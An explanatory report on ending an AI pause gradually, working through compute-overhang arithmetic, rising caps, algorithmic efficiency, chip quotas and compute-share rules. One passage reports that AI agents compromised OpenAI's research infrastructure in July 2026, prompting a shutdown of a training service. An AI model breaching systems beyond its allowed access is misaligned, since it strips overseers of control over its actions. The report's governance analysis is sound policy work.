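# Ending an AI pause gradually: rising compute limits and conditional restarts

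## What it means to end an AI pause gradually

An AI pause, or moratorium, is a binding or agreed halt to training AI systems that are more capable than existing ones or above a set size. Governments that had imposed a pause could end it all at once, leaving developers limited only by their money and hardware. They could also end it gradually, by replacing the ban with a limit that rises over the years. The limit could rise on a timetable or as developers meet safety conditions, which are findings required before each increase. A planned rise of this kind is called a ramp.

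Most designs for a ramp regulate compute, the computing power used to train, study and run AI models. Compute comes from specialised chips in data centres, which regulators can trace more easily than ideas or code. The size of a training run is measured in FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations it involves. A compute cap is a legal or agreed maximum on the compute used in a training run, held by one actor, or used in AI research as a whole. The policy essay Keep the Future Human gives an example in which the US executive branch asks every company that is based in the US, does business there or uses American-made chips to stop any new training run that might exceed 10^27 FLOP.

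A model's capability depends on algorithms as well as chips. If researchers find a training method that gets the same result from half the operations, each chip can in effect do twice as much training. Effective compute accounts for this by multiplying compute by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. An overhang is the capability gain that developers could make quickly if a restriction ended, and it is convenient to measure in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten.

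Suppose the cap stands at 10^27 FLOP, and by the time governments want to end the pause, the leading developers own enough chips for a run of 10^29. This overhang is a factor of 100. If governments remove the cap overnight, the next models may use 100 times the compute of the last ones. If the cap instead doubles every six months, the largest permitted run is 4 × 10^27 FLOP after one year, 1.6 × 10^28 after two, and 10^29 after about three years and four months. Developers reach the same model size, but they build and test smaller models on the way. If researchers had also found a tenfold efficiency gain that the pause kept them from using, the overnight jump would be a factor of 1,000 in effective compute. Chips would also keep improving while the cap rose, so the cap would have to rise faster than the hardware improved to close the gap.

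### The overhang argument

The best-known statement of the worry comes from an opponent of pausing. In *AI pause will likely backfire* (2023), written for an Effective Altruism Forum debate week, Nora Belrose pointed out that most pause proposals would stop the training of large models but not chip research. Stopping chip research is politically harder because the same graphics processors are used in consumer electronics and scientific computing. Between 2006 and 2021, the computing power these processors provided for a given price doubled every two and a half years. If that continued through a pause, AI systems would run at least 16 times faster after ten years and 256 times faster after twenty. When the pause ended, all of the added computing power would become available for training at once.

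Belrose objects to the jump because alignment, the work of getting AI systems to do what their developers intend, depends on feedback. As in other engineering, people build something, watch it misbehave, and correct it. When each system is only modestly stronger than the last, developers have time to do this, and they can use the previous generation, which they have tested, to help with the next. After a large jump, they may face a system they cannot correct. Belrose attributes almost all the catastrophic risk from misaligned AI to such sudden advances, so a policy that made one more likely would increase the risk it was meant to reduce.

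The factor of 16 amounts to just 1.2 orders of magnitude over a decade, and it covers only the price and performance of chips. Larger budgets and better algorithms would add to it. In Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*, Scott Alexander makes the same argument about a six-month pause, which might slow algorithmic progress very slightly and hardware progress not at all, so companies would make half a year's progress at once when it ended. That jump is small, but the worry grows with the length of the pause, and people who think alignment is hard want a long one.

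Belrose granted that an ideal pause would end gradually, over a fairly long period, but had two doubts. One was that the hardware legally available for training would still improve faster during the phase-out than it would have without a pause. That is true of any phase-out that returns to the old trend, because it has to make up the growth lost during the pause. A phase-out that stays below the trend avoids this but adds further delay. The other doubt was whether governments would produce "a carefully crafted phase-out schedule". Belrose saw little reason to expect one, since countries outside the pause would be catching up and pressure to lift it quickly would grow.

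Advocates of a pause have tended to respond to concerns about an overhang by proposing a broader pause. The campaign group PauseAI calls the overhang a serious concern in *Pausing AI development might go wrong. How to mitigate the risks?*, but maintains that there are strong arguments against its occurring. The group also supports halting the relevant hardware improvements, and would let development resume only once people can build provably safe AI. Stopping hardware research would reduce the overhang, if governments could manage it. The condition for resuming determines when the pause ends, but not how fast developers may move afterwards. People who have just decided they can build AI safely might still prefer to test that belief on a model twice as large before trying one a hundred times as large.

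### When an overhang matters

Zach Stein-Perlman of AI Impacts, a group that researches the course of AI development, argues in *Cruxes for overhang* (2023) that a cap on training compute leads to rapid progress later only if the cap ends suddenly or developers evade it, and only if they can then make up most of the progress they would have made without it. If a cap is stable and developers can't evade it, it doesn't matter what they would do without it.

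He sets out two simplified models of catching up. In the catch-up model, developers return to an underlying curve of progress as soon as they are free to, so a three-year pause ends with three years of progress more or less at once. In the resume model, developers start again at the old rate from the point where they stopped, so they stay three years behind the old trend permanently. There is no overhang in the resume model, and a ramp would only add delay. A leading company that pauses alone keeps its lead under the catch-up model but loses it under the resume model.

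Stein-Perlman thinks the truth is somewhere between the two but says he does not know where. One question that would help is how much weaker than GPT-4 a model would have been if someone had trained it in 2018 with as much compute. Another is whether a leading company in 2023 could have gone straight to 10^28 FLOP, several hundred times GPT-4's estimated size, without wasting most of the extra compute. The weaker the model from such a premature run, the more progress depends on things other than the number of chips. A good historical precedent would be a technology whose main input grew steadily until something external halted it, but he doubts that one exists.

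He does give reasons to doubt that developers would fully catch up. A team is better at a 10^28 FLOP training run if it did a 10^27 FLOP run the year before. AI products also bring in revenue, investment, skilled staff and data, and AI tools speed up research. A pause interrupts all of this, so developers come out of it with less experience and fewer resources than they would otherwise have had.

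As of 2026, AI systems do a growing share of AI research, and chips kept from frontier work during a pause could run very large numbers of these systems on the day it ended. *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, describes compute held back from capabilities work under an international agreement as "dry tinder" that could feed a very fast takeoff if the agreement dissolved. Stein-Perlman measured overhang mainly by the training run a developer could do. If stored chips can also run AI systems that do research, developers could quickly recover much of the experience they missed, and the catch-up model deserves more weight than it did in 2023, though nobody has measured how much more.

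Policy can control how suddenly a pause ends. Stein-Perlman lists several ways a ceiling on training compute might disappear: it expires without being renewed, a court strikes it down, the government repeals it after a change of mood or a scare about a foreign rival, or somebody meets the condition written into it. The last matters for any conditional restart, because a safety condition that removes the whole limit once developers meet it releases the overhang just as an expiry date would. To avoid the jump, each finding that developers have met a condition must raise the limit by only a bounded amount.

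He advises anyone designing a ceiling to "think about when your ceiling will end and what comes after". Instead of a ceiling that simply ends after a while, he suggests auditing training runs with safety tests, "or maybe gradually increasing ceiling", but he does not elaborate on the proposal. He does not claim that a jump would cancel the benefit of the delay before it. He leaves open how much worse it is to have two years of no progress and then two years' progress in an instant than to have the same progress spread evenly. He does think that time is most valuable when models are close to being very dangerous, because researchers then have stronger systems to study and a clearer idea of what they face. If he is right, a gradual increase is most useful in that period, when a jump would do the most harm.

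### Limits on growth without a pause

OpenAI, a leading developer, had raised the idea of holding AI to a chosen rate of growth before this exchange. In February 2023 it published *Planning for AGI and beyond*, on artificial general intelligence, which it defines as AI systems that are generally smarter than humans. OpenAI wrote that the most advanced developers might at some point need to agree to "limit the rate of growth of compute" used to create new models. The Future of Life Institute cited this statement a few weeks later in its open letter calling for a six-month pause, which Longterm Wiki reproduces.

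Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever published the second statement, *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), on 22 May. They wanted some coordination among the leading AI efforts and suggested two ways to do it. Major governments could set up a project that many existing efforts would join, or "we could collectively agree" to limit growth in frontier capability "to a certain rate per year". A new international organisation, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, would back the agreement and could inspect systems and require audits.

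OpenAI's February text concerns limits on growth in compute, an input to a model, while its May statement concerns limits on growth in capability, an output. A developer with better algorithms could stay within a compute limit while its models improved fast enough to exceed a capability limit. OpenAI gave no figure for either limit and did not present either as a way out of a pause. The May statement argued that stopping superintelligence altogether would take something like a global surveillance regime, and that even this might fail. It treated a growth limit as a substitute for stopping, whereas the ramp applies one after a stop.

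### The position in late 2026

No general pause is in force. Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, found no formal agreement to pause or slow down in August, though he thought the AI frontier had gone oddly quiet. On 8 December, Euronews' *Can OpenAI and Anthropic agree on when to slow down AI?* (2026) described the two companies as sharing data on how fast their models are improving but disagreeing on how to measure that progress and when to slow down.

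The closest thing to a restart so far happened inside one company. On 20 July 2026, OpenAI shut down a service that its researchers used for training, after finding that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It then restored the service with restrictions. Reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, stopped for two weeks on the newest models meant for release. The compute moved to other work, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI's chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. Two weeks is far too short for hardware to accumulate, but the episode shows that halting one kind of training does not have to leave chips idle.

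Opinion inside the companies has changed the most. On 28 July employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and other developers published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a short open letter. They wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then advance beyond anyone's ability to understand or control them. They added that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone, and asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". An early version of the letter's site listed 1,171 signatures, and Simon Willison later recorded 1,324. The signers included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, Jakub Pachocki and Shengjia Zhao.

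Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, pointed out that the signers did not ask anyone to slow down yet. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter. The signers are a small minority of staff. They make up 9.8% of Anthropic's employees, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's, according to a tally that Zvi Mowshowitz reprinted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, which used headcounts from LinkedIn. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who thinks AI could well destroy civilisation, accused the signers of understating the danger. Mowshowitz replied that the letter had to be vague to get so many signatures. Because it is vague, its signers may disagree about what to limit, how fast a limit should rise and what would justify raising it.

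In a September letter on the website of the New York State Assembly (2026), the lead sponsors of three state AI safety laws also called on the companies to set up a mutually agreed pacing framework immediately. They wanted the companies to work together until progress on safety had demonstrably overtaken progress on capability.

*How to pace the US frontier*, from the AI Futures Project, proposes a more detailed design. It treats a full pause as a stopgap, which the government could enforce by requiring companies to spend all their compute on serving customers. Training would then resume under one of two rules. Companies would have to either reserve most of their compute for customers and published safety research, or use only older or weaker models to automate their own research. Later, the government would regulate risk directly, through outside assessors. The group describes these proposals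 as tentative and the product of about a week's work. Its longer plan for an international slowdown, *AI 2040: Plan A*, came out earlier that summer. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), that plan's central recommendation is a verified deal between the United States and China, under which several companies in several countries would scale up slowly and in the open.

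## How a rising compute cap releases stored-up progress

The calculation below shows how large an overhang becomes during a pause and how long a rising cap takes to release it. It is a simplification made for this report and does not come from any published proposal.

The feasible run is the largest training run that the leading developers could carry out if no rule stopped them. Suppose it grows by g orders of magnitude (OOM) a year, including during a pause of P years, because companies keep buying chips. If the cap equals the feasible run when the pause begins and stays fixed throughout, the gap between them is gP OOM when the pause ends.

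The cap then starts to rise by r OOM a year. The feasible run is still growing by g a year, so the gap shrinks each year by the difference, r − g. Dividing the gap by this yearly shrinkage gives the length of the ramp:

years to close the gap = gP / (r − g)

If r equals g, the cap and the feasible run rise at the same rate and the gap never closes. If r is smaller than g, the gap widens.

If g = 0.6, the feasible run roughly quadruples each year, and a two-year pause leaves a gap of 1.2 OOM at restart, a factor of about 16. A cap that then rises by 0.9 OOM a year, or about eightfold, narrows the gap by 0.3 OOM a year and closes it after four years. The table shows the largest permitted run as a multiple of its size during the pause.

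| Years after restart | Cap removed at once | Cap rising 0.9 OOM a year | Cap rising 0.6 OOM a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 63 | 8 | 4 |
| 2 | 250 | 63 | 16 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 500 | 63 |
| 4 | 4,000 | 4,000 | 250 |

Sudden removal and the faster ramp reach the same point after four years. A run 16 times as large becomes legal on the first day under sudden removal and after 16 months under the ramp.

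The ramp still has to rise faster than the old trend, as Belrose pointed out. In the example, the permitted run grows eightfold a year, compared with fourfold a year without a pause. The length of the ramp depends only on the length of the pause and the ratio of r to g. If the cap rises twice as fast as the feasible run, the ramp lasts as long as the pause did. If it rises one and a half times as fast, the ramp lasts twice as long as the pause.

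Restraining chip production would change this. If governments held the growth of the feasible run to 0.2 OOM a year, a two-year pause would store up only 0.4 OOM, a factor of 2.5. A cap rising at the old trend of 0.6 OOM a year would then close the gap in a year, provided the restraint on chips continued during that year. If chip makers returned to the old rate on the day of the restart, the feasible run would also grow by 0.6 OOM a year, and the 2.5-fold gap would never close.

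Governments could also accept a cap that never catches up with the largest feasible training run. This works while the cap stays in force, but the overhang keeps growing. If the cap rises by 0.3 OOM a year and the largest feasible run by 0.6, a gap of 1.2 OOM (16-fold) grows to 2.7 OOM (about 500-fold) in five years. If the cap were then repealed or struck down in court, it would allow a far larger jump than the 16-fold jump the ramp was meant to prevent.

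All of this assumes that developers can use the whole gap, as in Stein-Perlman's catch-up model. The more they have to relearn how to do large runs, as in the resume model, the smaller the real jump is.

### How fast the feasible run is growing

The compute used to train frontier language models is growing about fivefold a year, or 0.7 orders of magnitude (OOM), according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* dashboard, updated in November 2026. The 90% range for the trend since 2020 is fourfold to sixfold. The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing more slowly, at about 2.5-fold a year, or 0.4 OOM. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* dates that pace back to 2024, after a surge in 2023.

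Training runs can grow faster than chip sales for a while, because leading companies can acquire a larger share of the world's chips, devote more of their own chips to training, and let each run go on for longer. None of these can continue indefinitely. Epoch AI found that frontier training runs have lengthened by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020, and that longer runs account for about a third of the growth in scale since 2018. Runs of more than about nine months make little economic sense, and on current trends developers will reach that limit around 2027. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* argues that once the top companies hold most of the world's AI compute, their compute can grow only about as fast as chip production. So g may fall from 0.7 towards 0.4 within a few years, with or without a pause.

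Company spending on compute is growing at a rate between these two. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts the growth at fourfold a year for Anthropic and threefold for OpenAI. The next table applies the formula to each rate, for a two-year pause and a cap that then rises by 0.9 OOM a year.

| Yearly growth of the feasible run | Where the rate comes from | Gap at restart | Years to close it |
|---|---|---|---|
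| 2.5× | Computing power of AI chips sold | 6× | 1.6 |
| 3× | OpenAI's compute spending | 9× | 2.3 |
| 4× | Anthropic's compute spending | 16× | 4 |
| 5× | Frontier training runs, central estimate | 25× | 7 |
| 6× | Frontier training runs, upper estimate | 36× | 13 |

The same schedule could take less than two years or as many as 13, because its length depends on the small difference between r and g. A government that fixed r in advance could easily misjudge how long its ramp would last. It would have more control if it set the cap to rise at a multiple of the measured growth rate. At one and a half times the measured rate, a ramp after a two-year pause takes four years in every row of the table.

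A pause could also change g. Epoch AI estimated that each tenfold increase in an AI project's compute adds about a year to its lead time, the delay between planning the project and deploying the result. Companies can buy tens of thousands of chips in about six months. A new data centre takes one to two years, a very large one two to three, and a new cutting-edge chip factory four to five. Much of the hardware that arrived during a two-year pause would therefore come from projects already under way when the pause began, so g would not fall much even if new investment stopped.

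Orders might fall after the first few years of a longer pause. According to the same analysis, investors prefer to expand in steps, checking the returns on one generation of models before they pay for the next. A pause on new models would deprive them of that evidence. The formula assumes constant growth, so it is probably more reliable for short pauses than for long ones. Still, forecasts of a slowdown deserve some caution. When OpenAI's stock of compute was growing about 2.2-fold a year, the lead-time analysis predicted that compute growth would soon slow, but the later estimate that OpenAI's spending triples each year shows no sign of a slowdown.

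### Better algorithms under a flat cap

Algorithms can keep improving under a compute cap. If the cap rises by *r* orders of magnitude (OOM) a year and algorithmic efficiency rises by *a* OOM a year, effective compute grows by *r* + *a* OOM a year. Under a flat cap, *r* is zero, but effective compute still grows by *a*. If efficiency triples each year (about 0.5 OOM), then after two years under a flat cap, developers can do a training run equivalent to one nine times as large as the biggest they could do at the start, with the same number of operations.

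Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), allowed for this in a 2023 TIME article, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*. He called for governments to shut down all large clusters of AI chips and all large training runs, and to set a ceiling on the computing power anyone may use to train an AI system. He said they should then "move it downward over the coming years" to make up for more efficient training algorithms. With efficiency tripling each year, a ceiling of 10^27 FLOP would have to fall to about 3.3 × 10^26 after one year and 1.1 × 10^26 after two to keep effective compute constant.

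Yudkowsky wanted a shutdown, but the same arithmetic applies to a gradually rising cap. To make effective compute grow at a chosen rate, a government has to raise the cap at that rate minus the growth rate of efficiency. If it wants 0.5 OOM a year and efficiency is growing by 0.5 OOM a year, the cap should stay flat. If efficiency is growing by 1 OOM a year, the cap has to fall by 0.5 OOM a year, even though the government intends AI to advance.

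Estimates of efficiency growth differ much more than estimates of compute growth. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, from February 2026, lists three. Epoch AI found that the compute needed for a set level of performance halves about every eight months, Dario Amodei guessed that efficiency grows about fourfold a year, and Gundlach and colleagues (2025) estimated threefold a year in *The Price of Progress*. All three imply halving times of six to eight months.

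The agreement among these estimates is weaker evidence than it looks because they do not all measure the same thing. Gundlach and colleagues studied the falling price of running models that reach a given benchmark score. They used only open models, to exclude the effects of competition on prices, and adjusted for falling hardware prices, which left an improvement of about threefold a year. A cap on training concerns the cost of producing a model, which may not fall at the same rate as the cost of running one.

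Other estimates are higher. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, which counts better data as well as better algorithms, concludes that the training compute needed for a given capability falls severalfold each year, "possibly even ten times or more". MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates a much faster fall of 1.76 orders of magnitude, or about 60×, a year. It tracks the least training compute used so far to reach each level of capability, measures how quickly that amount fell, and averages the results across levels using subjectively chosen weights.

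The MIRI figure is for catching up with a capability that some model already has. Reproducing a known result may be much easier than getting it for the first time, so the figure is probably a poor guide to how fast leading developers would advance under a flat cap. It is more relevant to smaller developers trying to reach the level where the leaders stopped. If efficiency improves 60-fold a year for them, a developer with a hundredth of the leaders' compute could get there in a little over a year. At threefold a year, it would take more than four years.

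### Unused algorithms as a second stored gain

Whether better algorithms build up unused during a pause depends on what the pause forbids. If it limits only the number of operations in a training run, developers can use each new method in their next permitted run, and their models improve gradually. If it forbids any model more capable than those that exist, developers have to leave the new methods unused. Under either rule, developers can't benefit from a method that helps only in very large runs until the cap rises.

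Developers could use these stored methods on the first day of a restart, before the cap rose. If algorithmic efficiency grew by 0.5 OOM a year during a two-year ban on more capable models, the first run at the old cap would have ten times the effective compute of the last run before the pause. Raising the cap gradually from its old level would therefore spread out the gains from hardware, but the stored gains from algorithms would still arrive all at once.

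To prevent that jump, the cap would have to restart below its level during the pause, which in the example means 10^26 FLOP instead of 10^27. The total overhang is then (g + a)P. With g = 0.6 and a = 0.5, that is 2.2 OOM, or a factor of about 160. A cap that rises by 0.9 OOM a year would take a little over seven years to release it, compared with four years for the hardware part alone.

A government would need a good estimate of a to choose the starting point. If efficiency had grown tenfold a year, the cap would have to restart at a hundredth of its old level instead of a tenth. During a ban on more capable models, no new frontier models would exist from which to measure the gain, but developers could still demonstrate it by matching an existing model's test scores with as little compute as possible.

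### How much research a cap would stop

Researchers need compute to find better algorithms, so a cap might slow efficiency growth as well. The main study of this question is *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025), by Peter Barnett of MIRI. Barnett listed 36 innovations used in pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, for Meta's Llama 3 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3. Meta and DeepSeek had both published unusually detailed accounts of their methods. For each innovation, he used the original paper to estimate the total operations in its experiments and the speed of the hardware its researchers used.

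The two quantities correspond to two kinds of cap. A FLOP cap limits how many operations an actor may perform in a given period, for example 10^21 a month. A hardware cap limits the combined speed of the chips an actor may own and use. Barnett's example is 5,000 trillion operations a second, which allows five of Nvidia's H100 chips or 16 of its older A100s. He then counted how many of the 36 innovations would have fitted under caps of different sizes.

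Even a very strict cap, whether on FLOP (the training compute of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model) or on hardware (eight H100s), would have allowed about half of them. The experiments for the transformer, the design behind almost all current language models, took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP on a single machine with eight chips.

The two caps would have blocked different research. Nine of the innovations needed a negligible number of operations, and most of these were faster ways of performing the same mathematics. Researchers could show that these worked without training a whole model, but several required many chips at once. ZeRO, a method for splitting a model's memory across machines, needed hardware equal to about 50 H100s. A strict hardware cap would have stopped that work, but a FLOP cap would not have affected it.

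Barnett concluded that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. His conclusion applies even more strongly to a pause on frontier training. The most demanding experiments behind the 36 innovations he listed took about 4 × 10^23 FLOP, less than a two-thousandth of a 10^27 FLOP cap, so researchers could have developed all 36 during such a pause.

His figure of one half is less reliable as a forecast. The number of operations needed for an innovation grew by a factor of about 2.5 a year, excluding innovations that needed almost none, and the hardware needed grew by a factor of about 2.1. Nine of the 14 innovations on his list from 2023 and 2024 took more than 10^22 FLOP, compared with three of the 22 earlier ones. Part of the difference may come from developers testing their own methods at large scale before using them, which a smaller study could have avoided.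 If the trends continue, the median innovation in 2028 will need about 10^24 FLOP and 1,000 H100s, and Barnett thinks caps at those levels might slow progress. Those caps would still be 10 to 100 times below what developers used to train frontier models in 2025.

The study's other limitations bias its results in both directions. Published papers leave out failed experiments, so the research used more compute than Barnett's totals show. But researchers under a cap would use compute more sparingly, and might look for methods that need less of it. The count also gives the transformer the same weight as a minor adjustment. It excludes the secret methods of companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and everything after pretraining, including reinforcement learning, which has since become much more important.

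A cap on training would still let developers run more AI systems that do research. Tom Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, asks whether AI can keep improving AI with compute held fixed. He notes that more research labour has already about doubled the speed of progress without a matching acceleration in compute. This is evidence against the view that a shortage of compute for experiments must hold research back, but he thinks it could still do so later. Progress might also be much slower under a fixed cap if many of the best algorithms emerge only at larger scales. In that case, a flat cap would restrain capability more than Barnett's count suggests, and raising it would give developers new algorithms as well as more compute.

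### The pace of progress in late 2026

The doubling that Davidson refers to comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems, had unusual access to Anthropic's internal evidence. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises METR as finding that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own contribution to research probably explains most of the increase. Outsiders cannot fully check this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. If the finding is right, estimates of efficiency growth from 2025 are probably too low, and a cap based on them would let effective compute grow faster than its designers intended.

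METR also tracks capability through the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long a human expert would take. Its first estimate, in March 2025, was that time horizons on its largely software-based tasks were doubling about every seven months, or slightly more than tripling each year. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported in November that capabilities relevant to AI research were improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure.

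Doubling times estimated from METR's data seem fairly robust. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long humans take on each task, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons themselves were less certain, and a systematic error in the human times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 either way. The tasks are also tidier than most real work. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, they are self-contained and have success criteria that a computer can check, and AI agents do worse on messier tasks. In May 2026 METR warned that its task suite could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

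The doubling time for time horizons gives a sense of how much progress a pause might store up, but it cannot be used as g or a in the formula because time horizons reflect compute, algorithms and data together. With a doubling every seven months, time horizons would grow about elevenfold in two years. If progress has since sped up as much as METR's assessment of Anthropic suggests, they would now grow considerably more in that time.

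## Which quantity the limit should apply to

A government could raise a cap on the size of training runs in steps. It could instead limit the chips a company holds, the share of its compute that goes into making models more capable, the scores its models may reach in tests, or the age of the models its researchers use. The choice affects how much of the progress stored up during the pause is released on the first day of a restart, because some of these limits would allow a very large training run immediately.

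### Operations per training run

The total number of operations in a training run is convenient to regulate, and *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article in The George Washington Journal of Law & Technology, gives several reasons. A developer can estimate the figure before training starts, and an inspector can verify it afterwards. Only companies that can spend millions of dollars reach the highest levels, so a threshold spares small firms and university researchers. A government can raise the cap simply by publishing a larger number.

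Legislators already use training FLOP to decide which models safety laws cover, though not to forbid any models. Maldonado's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* reports that the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois apply to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The European Union presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk, but developers can try to rebut this. The European Commission can change the EU's figure without a new law, whereas California requires only a yearly reassessment. A rising limit would need something like the Commission's power, since a legislature could hardly vote on every step.

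*Keep the Future Human*, a policy essay by Aguirre (2025), proposes capping the total compute used to produce any model's output at 10^27 FLOP and the speed at which a model runs at 10^20 FLOP per second. Governments could adjust both numbers. Companies would also report their compute for much smaller models, at first through quarterly good-faith estimates and later with cryptographic proof. Chips could help enforce the caps by performing a licensed number of operations and then stopping until a regulator renewed the licence. Aguirre thinks most of the checking would involve only a handful of companies, because so few make AI chips. He accepts that the caps would become harder to maintain as hardware gets cheaper, and might matter less as algorithms improve.

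Regulators would first have to agree on what to count. Most estimates of training compute cover only the final pretraining run, while EU law also counts fine-tuning and generating synthetic training data. Under a hard cap, developers would have a strong reason to move work into whatever the count left out.

### Why training FLOP has become a weaker guide to capability

Training compute used to be a good proxy for capability because developers spent nearly all of it on pretraining. Pretraining's share was 90–99% when EU officials drafted the AI Act, according to *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, by Epoch AI staff and members of Google DeepMind. Since late 2024, developers have gained a great deal from reasoning training, which teaches a model to work through a problem at length before it answers.

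OpenAI's o1 shows how large these gains can be. OpenAI probably built it from GPT-4o with less than 10% more training compute. On GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, GPT-4o scored 48% and o1 scored 77%. On the hardest problems in a mathematics benchmark, the score rose from 50% to 95%. Some of the improvement came from letting o1 think for longer on each question. Epoch AI estimates that spending the same extra compute on pretraining would have made almost no difference.

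By 2025, more training compute no longer always meant a more capable model. GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but did better on many tasks, including coding and search. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that reasoning techniques let developers cut pretraining compute about tenfold for the same performance. A cap set between the two models' training compute totals would probably have blocked GPT-4.5 while allowing GPT-5, the more capable model.

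Epoch AI expected this reversal to be temporary. Developers were increasing the compute for reasoning training about tenfold every four months, so reasoning would soon take up much of the compute budget, and further gains would again need larger training runs. Even if that is right, regulators cannot predict when researchers will find the next method that gives so much capability for so little compute.

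A model's training total also leaves out some of the compute behind it. In distillation, a developer trains a small model to imitate a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities with 3% of its training compute. New York's frontier AI law at first covered distilled models, but Maldonado reports that legislators removed the provision in March 2026. In a restart, developers could use the strongest models from before the pause to teach new ones, and a count of the new run alone would miss most of the compute involved.

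Developers can also improve a finished model's performance by giving it more compute for each question. By one estimate, using 100 to 1,000 times as much of this inference compute usually cuts the training compute needed for the same performance by a factor of about 100. Caparelli Piochi, in *The Inference Gap*, argues that this lets models trained below a legal threshold match frontier capability. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) recommends that regulators monitor data, inference compute and new algorithms as well as training runs.

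Training FLOP is still useful for deciding which models to examine. Epoch AI expects the most capable models to keep coming from the developers that spend the most on compute. But the designers of a ramp have to know more precisely how much capability each increase will allow, at least roughly. They could correct for steady gains in efficiency by updating the cap, as described earlier. This works less well when developers change what training consists of.

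### Chips held

A limit on the chips each company holds would cover every use of them, including experiments, reasoning training and AI systems that do research. Regulators would add up the chips' speeds in FLOP per second. Roughly 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips have a total speed of 10^20 FLOP per second, and at full use they could complete a 10^27 FLOP training run in about four months. To raise the limit, a government would allow companies more chips or let chip makers produce more. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) suggests production quotas, a global registry of chips and identity checks on buyers.

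Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, considers whether governments could track the hardware. His system would have them move all large clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres and follow new chips from the factory. New chips are easier to track because a few factories make almost all the advanced ones. Chips already sold are harder to find because smugglers leave no formal records and governments may refuse to let foreign inspectors into military data centres.

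Most of the world's AI computing power is currently in relatively few large data centres. Yet even a small untracked fraction could defeat the limit if it were enough for a dangerous training run, and better algorithms keep reducing the amount needed. If efficiency triples each year, a run that takes 100,000 chips today would take about 1,200 in four years, and inspectors would have to look for clusters of that size. A chip limit also offers little protection once a dangerous model exists and people have copied it, because, as Barnett notes, a few chips can run a model that took 10,000 or 100,000 to train.

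A chip limit is also blunt and expensive, because it reduces a company's capacity to serve customers along with its capacity for research. For a restart, though, a quota on chip production has the advantage of shrinking the overhang itself, since it leaves fewer chips that companies could suddenly switch on.

### Shares of compute

Governments could instead let companies keep all their chips and regulate how they use them. The AI Futures Project takes this approach in its US proposals. It suggests a full pause as a stopgap, during which companies could use their compute only for external inference (running existing models for customers) and would have to leave the rest idle. This is relatively easy to check because any training breaks the rule. Some gains would still accumulate under a complete ban on training, because companies could collect data for later training and their human researchers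 could keep finding ways to run models more cheaply.

When training resumed, companies would have to use at least 70% of their compute to serve customers and at least 25% for published safety research. The remaining 5% could go to capability research, which includes training runs, experiments and AI systems that do research. To speed up progress, the government would lower the two minimums.

The group insists on publication because it doubts that regulators could reliably distinguish safety research from capability research. A company that used the published share to improve its models would pay for all the work and then give its competitors the results. But if the publication rules are too strict, companies may keep their best code out of safety experiments to avoid revealing it, which would make the research less useful. The group would therefore begin with a safety minimum of around 5%,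 which would do little harm even if companies in effect spent it all on capability research. It would raise the minimum to perhaps 25% once companies were doing real safety work under the rules.

Auditors with the same access as a privileged employee would check how each company used its chips. Companies would also have to agree not to buy AI-generated data or train on their customers' data, because otherwise some of the compute used to serve customers could help train the next model.

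The AI Futures Project estimated the effect with its AI Futures Model, which simulates how AI research speeds up as AI automates it. The minimums took effect at the Automated Coder milestone, when AI fully automates software engineering. The group assumed that published safety research would help capabilities as much as another 5% of compute would, so companies in effect kept 10% for capability research. Most of the extra time came at relatively low capability levels, whereas the group would rather slow progress later, when the danger is greater.

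A fixed percentage also becomes less strict as companies buy more chips. Most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*. If a company that spends 60% of its compute on capability research has to cut this to 5%, its research compute initially falls by a factor of twelve. But if its total compute triples each year, 5% of the total will equal the original amount of research compute in a little over two years.

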